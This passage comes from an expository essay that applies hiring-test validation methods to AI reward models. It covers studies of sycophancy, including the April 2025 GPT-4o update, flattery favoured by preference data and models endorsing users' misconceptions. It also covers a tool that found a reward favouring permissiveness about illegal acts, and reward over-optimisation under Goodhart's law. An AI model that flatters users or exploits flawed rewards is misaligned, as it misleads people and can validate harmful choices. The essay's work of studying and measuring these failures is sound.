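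Naveed and Fain (2026) found in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* that approval can reveal little about accuracy. They used different instructions to create four versions of one model: an "objective" version that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic version, a strongly sycophantic version and an ordinary version with no special instructions. When a user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer on a benchmark, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then either discussed policy questions with one of the versions or used it for feedback on their emails.

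These people rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings of the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones did not differ significantly. An A/B test based on such ratings would have led to rejecting the most accurate version without revealing a problem with the least accurate one.

This result also complicates the usual explanation, because the more flattering version didn't make users any happier than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per version in each study, so they could have missed a small effect, and people discussing a four-day working week have few chances to catch a factual error. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises other experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted sycophantic models more.

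In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with users who enjoy flattery at first and later tire of it, but some never tire of it. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users who were still devoted to the model protested, partly because they found its successor cold.

### Do human preferences reward flattery?

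OpenAI could have known about this contaminant from published research. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which people had marked the more helpful one. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. From these features alone, a statistical model predicted people's choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

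In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model from Anthropic's training of Claude 2 on pairs of answers, one endorsing a user's misconception and one correcting it. The model scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time. But the correction didn't explain the user's mistake, while the sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. When the truthful answer did include an explanation, it usually scored higher, although the sycophantic answer still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95% therefore probably reflects a preference for detailed, persuasive writing.

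Agreement is also often the right response, since some users are correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built a grader that counts agreement as a fault only if the user's claim needed correcting. It first classifies the claim, for example as valid, invalid or contested, then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 examples, it matched the majority verdict of three human judges 92% of the time.

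They applied the grader to three datasets of human choices. HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, comes from paid crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

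| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User made a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

OpenAI lacked this kind of discriminant evidence, and the results differ by dataset. The crowdworkers favoured agreement mainly where it was warranted. Visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured it most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, which is plain contamination. Of the three groups, these visitors probably most resemble ChatGPT users pressing a thumbs button, since they were rating answers to their own questions.

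Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the effect of memory, which OpenAI suspected of making sycophancy worse in some cases. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not remove the problem. The same researchers trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was about three points higher than that of models whose judges were told to play those values down. However, the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

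Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

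These findings better explain why assistants in general are sycophantic than why one GPT-4o update was more sycophantic than its predecessor. None of the three models learned from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the evidence by proving that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the highest-reward answers. Whether they are over-represented depends on the preference data and the model's starting point, so some training runs should increase sycophancy and others reduce it.

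### A validation file for the update

An employer who has to justify a hiring test records what the test is for, what could be wrong with it and what evidence supports it. A similar file for the April update might have looked like this:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Intended construct | Helpfulness as the Model Spec describes it; the Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy |
| Measure | A weighted combination of reward signals, including users' thumbs ratings |
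| Suspected deficiency | Users often rate an answer before they know whether it is true or whether the advice works |
| Suspected contamination | Flattery, agreement with the user, a warm tone |
| Evidence held | Good offline results; approval in A/B tests; unease among some testers |
| Evidence missing | Discriminant: whether scores stay flat when only the flattery increases. Convergent: whether experts' verdicts on accuracy, or users' later reports, agree with the thumbs ratings |
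| Decision | OpenAI released the update on 24 April 2025 |

OpenAI should not have released the update without discriminant evidence, meaning a result showing that the model could be helpful without being more flattering. It knew about the contaminant and had just added a signal that was likely to contain it. Sharma and colleagues had published a suitable test 18 months earlier. They asked a model to comment on the same piece of writing several times, sometimes saying that the user liked it and sometimes that the user disliked it. Any extra praise was flattery, because the writing hadn't changed. OpenAI could have run this test on the old and new versions and compared the results.

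Arguing that the testers' unease should have settled the matter relies on hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and its accounts do not show how often testers had misgivings about updates that turned out fine. If they often did, a rule that let unease block a release would have blocked good updates too. The gap in the evidence OpenAI had on 23 April is a fairer basis for criticism, because OpenAI could have seen it at the time.

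A test for sycophancy might not have produced a clear failure. Steven Adler, who once led testing for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, thinks the company should certainly have run one, but he also asks what it would have shown. Ordinary models are already sycophantic, so OpenAI would have needed to decide in advance how much sycophancy was too much. Naveed and Fain's version without special instructions agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. OpenAI could have required the new version to be no more sycophantic than the old one, but the emails from March suggest that the old one may already have been too agreeable.

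The answer would also have depended on the test. Between fine-tuning and release, one of the models that Yang and colleagues studied became 8.7 points more likely to echo a user's opinions but 5.2 points less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. A developer who ran only the second test would have concluded that sycophancy was falling. The setting matters too. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports different rates of sycophancy for the chat interface and the programming interface that developers use. Requiring discriminant evidence would have delayed the update, but only varied tests, run on the version of the product that people use, would have had a good chance of stopping it.

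### Recovering a reward's objectives in words

A developer can test for a contaminant only after someone has thought of it. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present a tool called Obj-Disco that tries to find what a reward favours without a list of suspects. It uses copies of a model saved at several points during training, along with the reward's scores for their answers, and builds up a short list of objectives in plain words:

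1. Take 100 random prompts and keep the 25 for which the list so far predicts the reward worst. (At the start the list is empty.)
2. Show a language model how the answers to these prompts changed during training, and ask it to describe the trend in short phrases.
3. Have a language model score the answers on each phrase, and pick the phrase that most improves the prediction of the reward.
4. Keep that phrase only if other AI judges who read it give similar scores, and if the scores follow a regular trend over training. Then start again.

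The result approximates the reward as a weighted sum:

reward ≈ w₁ × objective₁ + w₂ × objective₂ + …

Chen and colleagues tried the tool on a public reward model designed to promote helpfulness. In one run, the tool found that the model rewarded specific and clear practical advice (weight 0.35), long answers (0.27) and "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). People can check such a list against the developer's behaviour document, as the Army's sergeants checked task lists against the job. They would expect to find clear advice there, might question length, and would object to the permissiveness. This check provides a form of content evidence, but about what the model rewards rather than which questions the developer asked.

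To test the lists' accuracy, the researchers trained new models on the recovered objectives and scored their answers with the original reward. The new models consistently reached more than 90% of the score of models trained on the original reward. This is good evidence that the lists captured the main objectives, but little evidence about minor ones, because a list could leave out an item with a weight of 0.08 and still come close on average. People found the resemblance weaker. When they picked which of four answers was most like the original model's, they chose the Obj-Disco model's answer 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the best rival method and 25% for guessing.

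The tool is also inconsistent. In 34 runs on the helpfulness reward, it found a misaligned objective 58.8% of the time, compared with 20.6% and zero for two simpler methods. A variant that chose from a fixed list of 15 objectives found one 44.1% of the time, close enough that the difference could be chance. A single run of the tool therefore misses the fault about four times in ten. If runs are independent, five in a row would all miss it only about once in 80 attempts (0.412⁵ ≈ 0.012), so a developer should run the tool several times. The objectives it lists also vary between runs, with one run finding more permissiveness about illegal acts and another finding less endorsement of them.

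Chen and colleagues also used the tool to repair a reward, replacing an objective that favoured detailed descriptions of illegal activity with one that discouraged harmful advice. After they retrained the model, ten further runs of the tool found no misaligned objective. If the fault had survived at its old strength, the tool would have been very unlikely to miss it ten times in a row, given its earlier miss rate, so the repair probably worked.

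OpenAI could in principle have used a tool like this in 2025, since it had the saved copies of the model that the tool requires and outsiders usually lack. It is less certain that the list would have alerted anyone to the problem. When Chen and colleagues compared three public reward models, they found that one of them favoured "empathetic validation and normalization of feelings", with a weight of 0.44. A reviewer would probably approve of that phrase, which describes a good answer to a user who has just lost a parent. But it also describes the answer ChatGPT gave to the user who wanted to celebrate hunger pangs. To tell whether a reward distinguishes between these cases, a developer has to score validation separately where it is warranted and where it is not, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did.

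## The 2022 re-estimate of how well hiring tests work

For more than two decades, personnel psychologists usually consulted a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter to find out how well a type of hiring test works. In 2022 Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens argued that many of the accepted validity coefficients were too high. They mainly objected to earlier researchers' statistical correction of the raw correlations. Developers who compare a reward model or an AI judge with human raters face similar choices about what to correct and what to report.

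### The 1998 ranking

Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* used meta-analysis, which pools the results of many separate studies, to summarise 85 years of research and rank selection methods by how well they predict overall job performance. Tests of general mental ability ranked near the top. Schmidt and Hunter recommended building hiring around these tests, partly because employers can give them to applicants for almost any job, including people with no experience.

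That advice assumes that a test which works in one job will work in others, a claim called validity generalisation. Earlier psychologists had mostly believed the opposite. The same test would predict performance well in one factory and hardly at all in the next, so they concluded that every employer needed its own study. Schmidt and Hunter attributed much of this variation to small samples. The standard error of a correlation r in a sample of n people is roughly

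(1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

If a test's true correlation with performance is 0.25 everywhere, and each employer studies 70 workers, the standard error is 0.11. About 95% of the studies will then produce correlations between 0.03 and 0.47, and employers with results at opposite ends of that range will think they have very different tests.

A meta-analyst estimates how much of the variation between studies chance would produce and subtracts it. Suppose the correlations in a set of such studies have a standard deviation of 0.15, or a variance of 0.0225. Chance accounts for about 0.0127 of this, which leaves 0.0098, or a standard deviation of 0.10. The true correlation could then plausibly be 0.10 in one workplace and 0.40 in another, so an employer who had done no study could be fairly confident that the test would be of some use, but would not know how much.

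Hough and Oswald (2023) note in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, a commentary on the re-estimate, that the standard deviations around Sackett and colleagues' averages are often large.

### Correcting for an unreliable criterion and a narrow sample

Meta-analysts rarely report the average of the raw correlations as their main result. They correct it first, usually for two things.

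One is the unreliability of the criterion. Most studies measure performance by a supervisor's rating, and two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree. If a rating consists of the worker's true performance plus random error, the error can't correlate with the test, so it pulls the observed correlation down. The reliability of the ratings, r_yy, is the share of their variance that isn't error, and researchers can estimate it from the correlation between two supervisors' independent ratings. The correction is

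corrected r = r / √r_yy

With an observed correlation of 0.25 and a reliability of 0.6, the corrected value is 0.25 / √0.6 = 0.32. Researchers don't usually make the same adjustment for errors in the test, because an employer has to hire on the scores the test actually gives.

The other correction is for range restriction. An employer can measure the performance only of people it hired. If it hired those with high test scores, their scores are bunched together, and differences within a narrow band predict less than differences across all applicants. Let U be the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. Then

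r' = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

The formula follows from assuming that an extra point on the test predicts the same gain in performance among applicants as among those hired, and that performance varies equally around the prediction in both groups. If the standard deviations of scores and performance among those hired are both 1, the test explains r² of the variance in performance and leaves 1 − r² unexplained. Among applicants, the standard deviation of scores is U times as large, so the explained variance grows to r²U² while the unexplained variance stays the same. The total variance is then 1 + r²(U² − 1), and dividing rU by its square root gives the correlation among applicants.

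If the standard deviation among those hired is 0.67 of the applicants', U is 1/0.67, or about 1.49, and an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36. Applying both corrections raises it to about 0.45. (This corrects for unreliability first, on the assumption that the reliability figure came from people already hired.)

Both corrections have a reasonable aim, to estimate how well the test would predict true performance among all applicants. But they account for nearly half of the 0.45, so the figures used for reliability and range restriction matter almost as much as the data.

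### The objection to the restriction correction

Many validation studies don't record how widely applicants' scores varied, so nobody can calculate U for them. Meta-analysts therefore applied estimates of U from the studies that did report it to the rest. Sackett and colleagues argued that this systematically overcorrected the results, because the studies that reported restriction were often unlike the others.

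The difference between predictive and concurrent studies is central to the argument. In a predictive study, the employer may have used the test itself to choose people, which can restrict the scores severely. In a concurrent study, the employer usually hired the staff by some other method. Their scores are restricted only to the extent that this other method is related to the test. If the two correlate at ρ, and hiring reduced the standard deviation on the other method to a fraction u of its former value, the standard deviation on the test falls to

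√(1 − ρ²(1 − u²))

of what it was among applicants. Suppose a company hired the better half of its applicants by interview, which makes u about 0.60, and interview scores correlate 0.3 with the test. The standard deviation of test scores among its staff is then 97% of the applicants'. Correcting for that barely changes the result. To bring the figure down to 67%, the interview would have to correlate 0.93 with the test, or 0.81 if the company hired only the best tenth.

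In a made-up meta-analysis, ten studies each find a correlation of 0.25 between test scores and performance ratings, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.6. In two of the studies the employer hired on the test, and the ratio is 0.67. The other eight are concurrent, with a ratio of 0.97. Correcting each study by its own ratio gives 0.45 for the two and 0.33 for the eight, an average of 0.36. Applying 0.67 to all ten gives 0.45. If an employer picks two applicants at random, the higher scorer will be the better worker about 62% of the time if the correlation is 0.36 and 65% if it is 0.45. The test is still worth using, but an employer who relied on the higher figure would have overestimated its benefit.

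Psychologists who defend the older corrections reply that current staff are a selected group too. Employers dismiss some weak workers and promote some strong ones, and a company may have screened applicants with a method much more like the test than an interview is. Uncorrected concurrent studies will therefore usually give a figure that is somewhat too low. Sackett and colleagues answer that a correction needs a credible estimate of the restriction in the studies it is applied to, and that without one it is better to accept a conservative figure. The arithmetic supports this position unless employers' earlier methods closely resembled the test. Many old studies lack the hiring records needed to show how often they did, so the dispute is hard to settle for the studies that matter most.

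### The new ranking

Hough and Oswald list several of the revised averages. All are correlations with overall job performance.

| Method | What it is | Revised validity |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Every applicant answers the same planned questions | 0.42 |
| Biodata, scored empirically | Questions about past experience, weighted by what has predicted performance | 0.38 |
| Work sample | Applicants do part of the job | 0.33 |
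| Assessment centre | A set of simulated tasks, mostly for managers | 0.33 |
| Situational judgement test | Applicants choose how to respond to a described problem | 0.26 |
| Biodata, scored rationally | The same kind of questions, weighted by theory | 0.22 |
| Unstructured interview | The interviewer asks whatever seems useful | 0.19 |

The structured interview now ranks highest of the methods studied. The average estimate for tests of general mental ability is lower than in earlier meta-analyses, which Hough and Oswald consider perhaps the most important finding. Methods designed for a particular job generally predict performance better than measures of broad qualities such as ability or personality, contrary to what most psychologists had concluded from the 1998 review.

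The correction may explain only part of the drop. Sackett and colleagues also suggest that work now depends more on teamwork and dealing with people than it did in the manufacturing jobs common in the older meta-analyses. If so, part of the old figure was right for those jobs but is now out of date, and no formula for range restriction can correct for that change in the work.

Hough and Oswald welcome the new figures as an important correction, but call the ranking "somewhat unhelpful". It compares unlike things, because an interview is a method and mental ability is a construct. An interviewer can ask questions that measure ability, dependability or almost anything else. They think structured interviews do well largely because their designers usually start from a job analysis and ask about the same qualities that supervisors later rate. On this view, validity depends on how closely the predictor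 and the criterion match.

Their clearest evidence comes from medical schools. A situational judgement test about dealing with people predicted performance in schools that emphasised patient care but not in schools that emphasised basic science. The biodata figures also look different in this light. The table shows empirical scoring well ahead of rational scoring, but the meta-analysis behind those figures found that the two did about equally well when the performance ratings matched what the questions were designed to measure. (Project A had found a similar pattern when it split performance into five parts.)

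However, another meta-analysis, which Hough and Oswald cite, found that matching a narrow mental ability to the tasks in a job made little difference to validity. It attributed this to performance measures that were too broad to reveal the benefit. That is plausible, but the same explanation could account for almost any failure to find an effect of matching, so it needs to be tested in a study with narrower performance measures.

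A match can also raise a correlation for a bad reason. Likeable people may do better in interviews and get better ratings from their supervisors, regardless of how well they work. Some of the structured interview's 0.42 may therefore come from shared contamination, as happened when OpenAI used users' approval both to train GPT-4o and to test it. Neither correction removes this contamination, and dividing by the square root of the reliability makes it worse, because the formula treats everything supervisors agree on as true performance, including their liking for the same people.

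For a new job, Hough and Oswald recommend synthetic validation. An employer breaks the job into components, such as technical work or dealing with customers, uses evidence from other jobs to estimate how well each test predicts each component, and combines the estimates. This method generalises less broadly than the 1998 ranking, only from a component in one job to the same component in another. It could suit AI assistants too, but only if a reward that measures, say, factual accuracy well in legal questions also measures it well in medical ones.

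### Raw figures and the choice of sample

Sackett and colleagues could redo the calculations because earlier researchers had published raw correlations alongside the corrected ones. Developers who report how well a reward model agrees with human raters should also publish both raw and corrected figures, so that readers can correct the raw figure themselves and redo the correction when someone finds a better method.

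The range of quality in a sample matters as much when testing reward models as when testing job applicants. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate 0.5 with experts' ratings on a set of answers that runs from excellent to useless. If a developer then tests it only on answers from a strong assistant, whose quality varies half as much, the same formula with U = 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.28. Both figures are correct for their own samples, but the 0.5 would mislead a developer who needed the reward model to choose between good answers. The formula also assumes that the relation between score and quality stays the same across the range, which may fail once training pushes an assistant to produce unusual answers that score highly.

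Selection can also make agreement look better. If a benchmark includes only pairs of answers that people see as very different in quality, both humans and models should find it easier than a random sample. Developers often have good reason to do this, because a label that nobody agrees on is no use for marking. But the resulting score applies to clear cases, while much of a reward model's work in training is separating close ones.

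### How reliable are expert judgements of research?

Criterion reliability is the part of this method that AI researchers can adopt most directly, and a recent benchmark shows how much it affects how a score should be interpreted. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. These proposals have no answer key, so the criterion was the opinion of experienced researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the proposal the researchers preferred in 60% of 92 pairs. The researchers would have matched the labels an estimated 77% of the time.

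Baig and colleagues had a language model write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. For each question, four of the researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each researcher also reported weak, medium or strong confidence.

The first scores were very unreliable. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers in the other pair agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement across all levels of confidence was 49% afterwards. But agreement reached 68% for preferences held with strong confidence after discussion, and requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised it further. The benchmark contains only pairs of proposals that pass both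 filters, drawn from 50 of the proposals.

The 77% therefore describes agreement in unusually clear cases. Before any filtering, the same study found that safety researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. The filters still make the benchmark more useful, because nobody can measure a model's judgement against labels that are close to random.

The 77% is itself an estimate, because many pairs combine proposals that answer different questions, and often no single outside researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one score for each proposal from researchers outside the pair that had produced the label, and counted how often the labelled winner had the higher score. They could do this for 85 of the 92 pairs. A more common method, which uses only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs.

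An unreliable criterion also limits the score that a perfect judge could get. Suppose that each pair has a right answer, that the label and the outside researchers are equally likely to find it, and that their mistakes are independent. For them to agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then match 87% of the labels, and a model that matches 60% would be right about 64% of the time. This is the psychologists' correction in another form. On a scale where chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the researchers' 77% becomes 0.54 and the model's 60% becomes 0.20. Dividing 0.20 by √0.54 gives 0.27, which converts back to 64%. The correction raises the model's score but widens the gap between the model and the researchers from 17 points to 23.

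Whether the correction is justified depends on why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and classified the causes. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, which is random error of the kind the formula assumes. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Different weights suggest that "a better proposal" covers more than one construct, as "helpful" does, so correcting for unreliability would treat a real difference of opinion as noise. The same doubt applies when supervisors disagree because one values speed and another values care.

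The small number of pairs also makes the scores imprecise. On 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about five percentage points, and Baig and colleagues give each model's score a margin of roughly ten points either way. They tested 19 models, and nearly all were indistinguishable from chance. If 19 models guessed independently, the highest score would be expected to be about 60%, which is what Fable 5 scored.

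Two results suggest that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, and rose by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time. It also matched the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, this implies that it matched only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On these pairs, models often judged a proposal by how well it answered the question, although the instructions warned against this. Their accuracy rose by 17 points when the researchers removed the question. This looks like contamination in the models' judgements, which would not have been visible from the overall score alone.

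Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance at judging research proposals, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The researchers' judgements may also have been hasty. They had 90 minutes to assess the proposals for five questions on their own and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion, and pointed out that the models had done little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might have raised the researchers' agreement, but agreement is only evidence of reliability. Ten people from two connected parts of the same field could agree because they share the same preferences. To check the labels' validity, someone would have to carry out some of the proposals and see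 which led to useful results.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used results of that kind as the criterion and reached a very different conclusion about AI research judgement. In this benchmark, a model designs experiments on a fixed problem, another AI system writes the code, and the score depends on how much computing the model needs to match the best human expert's result. The expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide partly because the benchmark has only eight tasks.

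Both benchmarks are presented as measuring part of "research taste", but they don't contradict each other, because a model could be good at planning experiments on a problem someone else chose and poor at judging which problem is worth working on. TasteVal avoids unreliable raters by leaving out the choice of problem, which is much of what TASTE was designed to measure.

The trend also depends on how Sherburn converts results into a score. Measured by computing saved, the best models' advantage doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The final results of the same experiments show no acceleration, with performance doubling every 14.6 months throughout.

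## Choosing the answers a reward model scores highest

Employers care about a test's validity coefficient because it determines how much the test will improve their hires. A developer can use a reward model to select answers in the same way, without training the assistant further. The assistant writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. AI researchers call this best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of answers. It has the same structure as hiring from n applicants for one vacancy, so the formulas that psychologists worked out for hiring in the 1930s and 1940s apply directly.

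### The gain from picking the best of n

Suppose that scores and true quality are jointly normal: each follows a bell curve, and they are related by a straight line with normal scatter around it. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be the correlation between them. An answer with score s then has an expected quality of r × s. Once we know an answer's own score, the scores of its rivals add no information about its quality. The expected quality of the winner is therefore r times its expected score:

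gain = r × m_n

Here m_n is the expected value of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Answers (n) | Expected top score (m_n) | Gain in quality if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

A gain of 0.88 standard deviations is large, since the average winner out of 16 is better than about 81% of the answers the assistant writes. But the gain grows slowly, because m_n increases roughly as the square root of 2 log n. A developer would need nearly 3,000 answers to double the gain from 16. Improving the reward model often takes fewer resources than generating more answers. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the gain as much as going from 16 answers to 36.

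### The hiring formulas

In 1946 the psychologist Hubert Brogden pointed out that r is the share of the possible gain that the test delivers, because an employer who could observe quality directly would gain m_n and one who relies on the test gains r × m_n. A test with a coefficient of 0.5 therefore delivers half the benefit of perfect knowledge, even though it explains only 25% of the variance in performance.

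Brogden later expressed the gain in money. If a worker one standard deviation above average is worth an extra $10,000 a year, and an employer spends $50 testing each of 16 applicants, hiring the top scorer is worth 0.88 × $10,000 − 16 × $50, or $8,000 in the first year. In best-of-n, the equivalent of the testing expense is the computing needed to write and score the answers. Going from 16 answers to 32 doubles that computing and adds only 0.15 standard deviations of quality.

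Employers usually fill many posts from one large pool, so they need a slightly different formula. O'Reilly's *Appendix B. The Naylor-Shine Table* gives the average performance of everyone above a cutoff score. This average depends on r, on the share of applicants hired and on the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. With r at 0.5, hiring the top sixteenth of a large pool gains 0.98, compared with 0.88 for hiring the best of each group of 16. The gain is larger because the employer can take several people from a strong group and nobody from a weak one, whereas an assistant has to answer every question.

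When an answer is either acceptable or not, the older approach of Taylor and Russell is more useful. Their tables, published in 1939 and reproduced in O'Reilly's *Appendix A. The Taylor-Russell Tables*, show what share of the people hired will be satisfactory. By the same reasoning, if half of an assistant's answers are acceptable and r is 0.5, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will be acceptable about 83% of the time.

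### Goodhart's law

"When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" is the usual wording of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen:

- regressional: choosing high scores also chooses errors that happened to raise the score;
- extremal: the choice reaches extreme cases, where score and quality no longer have their usual relation;
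- causal: someone acts in a way that changes the relation between score and quality;
- adversarial: another party with different aims exploits the measure.

The gain formula already accounts for the regressional form. The highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of 1.77 but an average quality of 0.88, so anyone who treats the score as the quality will expect too much. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably not the best player, but is still likely to be better than someone picked at random.

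The regressional form cannot lower expected quality when quality and error are normal and independent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that expected quality then rises steadily with the score. With r at 0.5, each extra point of score adds a quarter of a point of expected quality. If quality falls as n increases, there must be another cause.

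### Where the formula breaks

One possibility is that the relationship between score and quality is curved. Suppose longer answers are better up to a point, but the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond it. The expected quality of an answer with score s might then be 0.5s − 0.15(s² − 1) instead of 0.5s. The correlation is still exactly 0.5, because the extra term is uncorrelated with s when scores follow a bell curve. But the gain from choosing the highest-scoring answer falls from 0.52 with 16 answers to 0.47 with 64 and 0.18 with 1,000. Readers of a validation study that reported only the correlation could not tell this reward model from one whose gain keeps growing.

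Errors can also be rare and very large. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a quirk that adds eight standard deviations to its score and nothing to its quality. This lowers the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.48. With 16 answers the quirk seldom turns up, and the gain is 0.87. The gain peaks at about 1.14 with some 130 answers, then falls to 0.68 with 1,000, by which point most batches contain at least one answer with the quirk. (Beyond a few thousand answers the gain rises again, because several answers have the quirk and the rest of the score decides between them.)

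Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result about heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If the errors have a heavy enough tail compared with quality, a very high score is almost certainly due to a huge error, so the average quality of the answers above a cutoff returns to the overall average as the cutoff rises. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, average quality keeps improving as the cutoff rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that, for some heavy-tailed errors, higher scores even go with lower quality among the top-scoring answers.

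Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. One of them, a Starling model with 7 billion parameters, scored 16,000 answers from a chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. This suggests light-tailed errors. However, the researchers think that errors in practice probably depend on an answer's quality, and their favourable result assumes that they don't.

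Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use an exact formula that needs no bell curves. Rank an assistant's possible answers to a question from the lowest score (u = 0) to the highest (u = 1), and let Q(u) be the average quality at rank u. The expected quality of the winner is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n u^(n−1) du

The term n u^(n−1) is the weight that best-of-n puts on rank u. With 64 answers, about half the weight falls on the top 1%. Expected quality can fall as n grows only if Q(u) decreases somewhere, and with large n only the very top ranks matter. An overall correlation averages over all ranks, so it gives little information about quality at the top.

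Gui and colleagues also show that normally distributed errors can do harm if their spread is uneven. If a reward model's errors vary more for bad answers than for good ones, the most extreme scores will come mostly from bad answers. In one of their simulations of this problem, quality fell as n grew even though the reward model ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how far answers can be optimised against a reward model before their quality falls. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90% of the labels. They then optimised an assistant against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and checked the results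 with the gold model.

The proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. To describe it, Gao and colleagues measured how far the assistant's answers had moved from those of the original assistant, using a standard quantity called the KL divergence. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers. With d as its square root, two curves fitted the gold scores well:

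best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If quality peaked with 32 answers, the whole gain would be gone at about 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its prediction at 60,000. The curvature example produces the same shape, since m_n grows roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

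Larger proxies trained on more comparisons held up better, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger assistant did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one did. A penalty for moving away from the original assistant worked much like stopping training early and gave no measurable improvement beyond that.

The experiment could not show the effect of faults in the human judgements themselves, because the gold model's score was correct by definition.

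### Results since then

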